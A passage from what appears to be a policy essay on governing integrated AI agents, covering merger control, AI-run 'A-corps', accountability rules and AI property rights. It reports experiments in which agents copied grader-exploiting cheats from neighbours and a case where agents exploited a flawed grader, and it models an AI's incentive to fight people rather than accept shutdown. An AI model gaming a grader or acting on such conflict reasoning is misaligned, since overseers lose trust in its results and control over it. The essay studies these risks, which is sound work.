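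Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous work. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and no labels showed whether code had passed. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. But warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled the same cheat as accepted.

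*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 correctly in just under an hour when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a way to exploit it spread through a shared library, and the group appeared to solve the other 34.

Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with the same kind of flaw, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also did not always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. The results apply more to copies of one model than to rival developers' agents, and Claude's behaviour suggests that a mixture of models might slow the spread of cheating. But separately controlled agents are not independent if they read each other's work. If the warehouse and delivery agents shared a record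 of past schedules, one could pick up the other's bad habits without merging.

### Merger control

Competition authorities can already block mergers between companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that merger control and structural separation, which keeps parts of a business under different owners, can limit centralisation even where it would be efficient. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power, so governments may have reason to object even to a merger that lowers prices.

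But merger control would miss some kinds of integration. A company that expands by running more copies of its own agent does not acquire another company. Two companies could also commission a single agent to succeed both of theirs while keeping separate shareholders. Cartel rules might cover some of these agreements, but a merger rule designed for AI would have to consider who controls the agents' goals and resources as well as who owns the companies.

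Vaid's results suggest that keeping ownership separate would not be enough. For essential services, a regulator could also require competing systems to use different models and limit what they share. This would sacrifice some of the savings from coordination but lower the risk that all the systems fail together.

### Identity and liability

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that courts need when an AI causes harm. "Thin" identification connects the action to a responsible person. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could influence.

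Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Like the company Delaware has proposed, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI would need the A-corp's secret digital key to act for the company, and could use the key to give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would let a bank or supplier check these permissions within moments. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually make registration compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot check anything beforehand.

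The A-corp would also affect which agents integrate. An AI that gave full control to another with different goals could lose all the A-corp's money and would have no legal remedy. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect AI managers to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to hire others for limited tasks. Managers that chose badly would run out of money and computing power.

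An A-corp also gives shutdown a clear legal meaning. The A-corp survives if it keeps its property and contracts after one model stops running. Overseers of a merged system would therefore need the power to dissolve the A-corp as well as switch off particular models.

Fines can deter an A-corp only if it has enough to lose. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it gains $500 by cheating and courts detect one breach in twenty. If it owns only $2,000, it loses $100 on average and still profits from cheating. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' liability to what they had invested, but courts could make them pay more if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little capital. Compulsory insurance could also help. None of these measures would restrain a singleton, because no court could force it to pay.

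### Accountability rules

Another approach is to let systems integrate but keep particular people responsible for certain decisions. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that one organisation can be responsible for work that another does. If results are easy to check and responsibility is easy to transfer, a company can buy the work from outside. Otherwise, one organisation has to keep control of the evidence, the review and the final approval. For example, a merged agent could plan the whole night shift while a safety officer at the warehouse company still approved every load of dangerous chemicals.

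Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a problem they call rule debt. Companies used to build many rules into software that recorded each change and who approved it. When agents take over, these rules may end up as sentences in a prompt, with no owner, tests or history. Suppose the delivery company requires a supervisor's approval before any driver works more than ten hours. If a successor's instructions left out this rule, the company might not notice until a tired driver had an accident. Regulators could require the founders to list and test such rules before the handover.

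Human approval also takes time. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, a supervisor who needs five minutes for each can check 96 in an eight-hour day, or less than 1%. Anthropic points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Accountability rules are therefore more likely to work if they reserve human review for the few decisions that could do serious harm.

### Rights for AI systems

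Penalties and shutdown powers give an AI little reason to cooperate if it expects to lose everything anyway, but enforceable rights could give it something to lose. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning a conflict with people over resources worth 100, and the conflict would destroy 20 of that. On average, fighting would leave the AI with 8 and people with 72. If peace would leave the AI with nothing, it gains by fighting. A secure right to 12 would make peace better for both sides, because people would keep 88. Fearon used the same reasoning about states.

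Arbel and colleagues make a similarly practical case for letting AIs control property through A-corps, which does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. Courts can reward or punish an AI that needs resources for its goals. Property and contract rights would also give AIs less reason to merge for protection, because they could rely on the courts instead.

Such rights work only if both sides trust them to last. People might cancel an AI's rights once they had a safer replacement, and an AI that grew stronger might stop respecting people's property. Developers could also promise to preserve an AI after shutting it down, but Arbel and colleagues note that this would reassure the AI only if the preserved version had the same goals.

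Giving AIs rights could also make people easier to exclude. AIs that owned data centres and power stations would need people less. In the table above, people's maximum share falls from 40 to 12 when the amount AIs can produce without people rises from 60 to 88. If people owned A-corps, they would have a claim on that output for as long as courts could enforce it. Legislators could also grant AIs property and contract rights without a right to refuse shutdown. An AI could then spend its earnings on its own goals, but authorised people could still switch it off.
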